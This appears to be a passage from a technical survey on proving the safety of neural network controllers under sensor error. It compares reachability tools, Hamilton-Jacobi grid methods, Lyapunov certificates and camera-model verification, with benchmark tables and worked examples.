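*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) applies linear relaxation to loops with sensor noise. Its tool, Reach-LP, needs the network's weights, linear dynamics, and limits on the sensor error and outside disturbances. Reach-LP substitutes linear bounds on the network's output into the dynamics and finds the highest and lowest next value of each state variable.

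The comparison with other methods used an object that moves along a line, with a small network setting its acceleration. It covered five steps and had no sensor noise. Excess area is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Network and dynamics analysed | Run time | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
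| CL-SG-IBP | Separately | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | Together | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Together | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | Together | 670 s | 12 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP relax the network in the same way, so the 400-fold difference between them comes from tracking how the action depends on the state. The excess of 34 is probably less serious than it sounds, because the controller was steering the object toward a target and the true set was likely tiny by then. A version of Reach-LP was precise enough to prove that the object would reach its goal region and avoid a forbidden one.

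The test with noise used a simplified quadrotor drone with six state variables. Every reading could be wrong by up to 0.001, and disturbances of up to 0.005 acted on the drone's motion. Reach-LP computed useful bounds for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. It also handled a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. Everett and colleagues noted that the bounds still lose precision over many steps and that realistic models of cameras and similar sensors are still lacking.

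### Working backwards on a grid

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (November 2025) avoid the growing boxes in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis is an established way to find every state from which a worst-case disturbance can force a failure. It normally assumes the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal instead fix the controller and treat it, the sensor and the state estimator as one system, whose only outside inputs are the estimation error e and any physical disturbance.

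Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with a negative value inside the failure region. Leaving out physical disturbances, and in discrete time, the method computes

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the next state if the controller acts on x + e. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where V = l, and works backwards. V is then the closest the system can come to failure under the worst sequence of errors, and a positive value proves that the state is safe for the remaining time. The equation resembles the one for the strongest adversary in an SA-MDP, except that it records the worst moment rather than the total reward.

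The method stores V at each point of a grid. At a single point, x is one number, so both of its appearances in the dynamics must take the same value, which was not true with intervals. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Three variables with 100 values each need a million points, while the 12 variables of a full quadrotor model would need 10²⁴. The stored values are also numerical approximations, so a strict proof would need a margin for that error.

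In one example, a network estimates the position and heading of an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, using a wing-mounted camera. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin, Pinto and Bansal measured the network's errors on simulated images and set error limits that covered different shares of them. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. They could prove the starting state safe for limits covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

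That figure isn't the probability that a run is safe. If the camera took ten images a second and errors were independent, the chance that all 200 errors in a run stayed within the limits would be 53%. An error outside the limits wouldn't necessarily cause a failure, but the proof wouldn't cover that run.

The analysis also helped with controller design by showing that, at 99.7% coverage, the original controller was unsafe but others with different gains were safe. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated sideways position made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. One that reacted too strongly to heading let the aircraft drift off course while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

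In the second example, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 m in each direction every second until it turns on its headlights. Bounding the neural controller's actions took about 30 minutes, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. For a non-neural version of the controller, 10,000 random runs from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the calculation found. The results also show how long the rover can save energy by driving with its lights off and still be guaranteed safe.

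Lin, Pinto and Bansal also compared their method with the set-propagation tool NNV 2.0 on a three-variable rover model with position errors of up to 0.5 m. The table gives the volume of starting states that each method could not prove safe.

| Time covered | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
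| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The growing ratio fits the wrapping effect. A three-variable problem suits a grid, though, and the comparison says little about larger machines.

### How large a system can the tools handle?

An annual competition tracks how well set-based tools can prove whole trajectories safe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) gives the latest results, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. All of them read the exact state, so the problems are easier than those with sensor error.

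The largest system verified was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to climb to a set height and stay there during a five-second test. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each direction.

Two benchmarks show where the tools become too imprecise to prove safety. CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA could verify it only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension, or about 2.6% of its volume. In a 40-second spacecraft-docking task, no tool could prove safety for the full starting set, although JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting speeds. Simulated docking runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set of possible states grew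 uncontrollably. Overall, the tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025.

Training can make a policy much easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of possible states instead of single points.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A Lyapunov function can give a guarantee with no time limit. It assigns each state a number V (not the value function above) that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the state keeps approaching the target. Proving that V falls requires checking only one step from every state in a region, so errors don't build up from step to step.

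A single step might take the state outside the checked region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore certifies only the states where V is below some level c, with c low enough that all these states lie inside the checked region. Because V falls at each step, it stays below c, so the state can never leave the certified set.

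Sensor errors weaken the conclusion because a false reading can push the state away from the target. In the one-variable loop, |x| falls at every step only while it is above 1.5ε. The state therefore approaches a band of ±1.5ε and may never settle at zero. If the motor can't push harder than 1, the state must also start within ±10. The certificate then covers every starting state in that range for all time, as long as 1.5ε is below 10. With larger errors, no such certificate exists.

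Control barrier functions, which certify that a system stays inside a safe region without requiring it to approach a target, have the same limitation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal note that a version designed for measurement errors may not exist if the errors are too large.

### When the policy acts on an estimate

Many robots can't measure their whole state. A drone, for example, may measure its position but not its speed, so a program called an observer estimates the missing values from past readings. The estimation error follows its own dynamics, which a proof can use.

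Suppose the policy in the one-variable loop acts on an estimate with error e, and the observer halves that error at each step. Then

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.3e(t), e(t+1) = 0.5e(t).

|x| by itself is no longer a Lyapunov function, because a state at zero moves away if e isn't zero. But |x| + |e| works. Its next value is at most 0.8|x| + 0.3|e| + 0.5|e|, which is 0.8 times its present value. The state therefore returns all the way to the target, whereas treating e as an arbitrary error of up to ε would prove only that it approaches ±1.5ε.

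*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) brought such proofs to neural controllers. Most earlier work had covered only controllers that see the full state. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also treats the true state and the estimation error as one larger state, as in the example. The larger state adds inputs to the verification problem, and the observer is a second network to verify.

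These proofs cover errors that the observer gradually removes. If the readings are false at every step, the estimation error doesn't fade to zero, and the proof must also bound the error that each reading adds. Large observers are also hard to certify. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (September 2026), which studied a network that estimates both the state and an unknown disturbance, described the standard stability condition as extremely challenging to solve for high-capacity networks.

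### What a proof must assume about a camera

If the policy uses a camera, the analysis must account for the images it might receive in each state. Taking one recorded image and setting a small limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't cover them all, because a shadow or a wet road changes many pixels by a large amount.

The taxiing example avoids the question by setting limits on the error in the estimated position and heading. Its proof holds for any image that keeps the error within those limits, but the limits come from test images. Rain or glare that the tests didn't include could push the error beyond them.

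The alternative is to replace the camera with a generative network that turns a state into an image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft taxiing system modelled this way. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variations in the scene. The generator and controller together form one network that maps states to actions, so the analysis doesn't have to handle sets of images directly. Earlier researchers had shrunk the 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 grey ones to make verification possible, reducing each image from 216,000 numbers to 128.

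The original analysis assumed one control action per second. More frequent control usually keeps an aircraft closer to its path, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite results in which it reduced the area that researchers could prove safe, because each control step adds approximation error. They instead modelled a controller that acts continuously, and approximated it in each small cell of the state space with a linear controller plus an error margin. They then worked out which cells lead to which others. The number of cells is finite, so following these links until no new cells appear gives a result that holds for unlimited time.

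Later work has focused on the generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that generators built to produce varied images make the sets of possible images too loose for verification. It uses a model that produces one image per state, and splits the starting set where doing so most separates the controller's actions. But a single image per state leaves out changes in the environment. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) restores that variation and resolves more than 80% of the state space on a benchmark with colour images, leaving the rest undecided.

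In all these methods, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. An adversarial patch on the runway isn't covered unless the generator can produce images of it. Tests on real machines can help check whether the generator covers the images a vehicle will encounter, but they can't establish that it covers them all. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combined reachability analysis with an image generator in place of the camera, and tested the resulting controllers on simulated landings and on simulated and physical lane following. The controllers were considerably safer than those from earlier methods.

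### Proofs from equations and proofs from samples

| | Policy smoothing | Reachability analysis | Lyapunov certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Many episodes with added noise | Equations of motion, the policy, limits on sensor error | The same, plus a suitable function V |
| How far ahead it reaches | One episode, with a guarantee that weakens as the episode gets longer | Usually a fixed time, at most 40 seconds in the examples above, but unlimited time if the analysis divides the states into a finite number of cells | Unlimited time, from states in a certified region |
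| If the dynamics model is wrong | Still valid if the episodes came from the real machine | No guarantee, unless the analysis allowed for the difference | No guarantee, unless V falls by enough to absorb the difference |

A small mistake in the model can make the proven limit far too low. Suppose the displacement in the one-variable loop really grows by 25% a step without control, instead of the 10% in the model. The loop then multiplies displacements by 0.95 instead of 0.8, and sensor errors can push the state 6ε from the target, four times the proven limit of 1.5ε. At 35% growth the loop is unstable. An engineer who knows only that the growth is between 5% and 15% can still prove a limit of 2ε, which here is only a little looser than 1.5ε.

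The timing of the control actions can change the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its specification when the controller acted every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the same network as acting continuously and found a run that violated the specification.

Sampling can help check one assumption behind these proofs, that sensor errors stay within set limits. If the dynamics model is right and the errors stay within those limits throughout 99.9% of episodes, at least 99.9% of episodes are safe. The tester has to count whole episodes rather than single images, because errors in successive images are often related. The tester must also collect them with the policy running, because the policy determines which states the system reaches. But the estimate doesn't cover an adversary, who could cause errors outside those limits in every episode.
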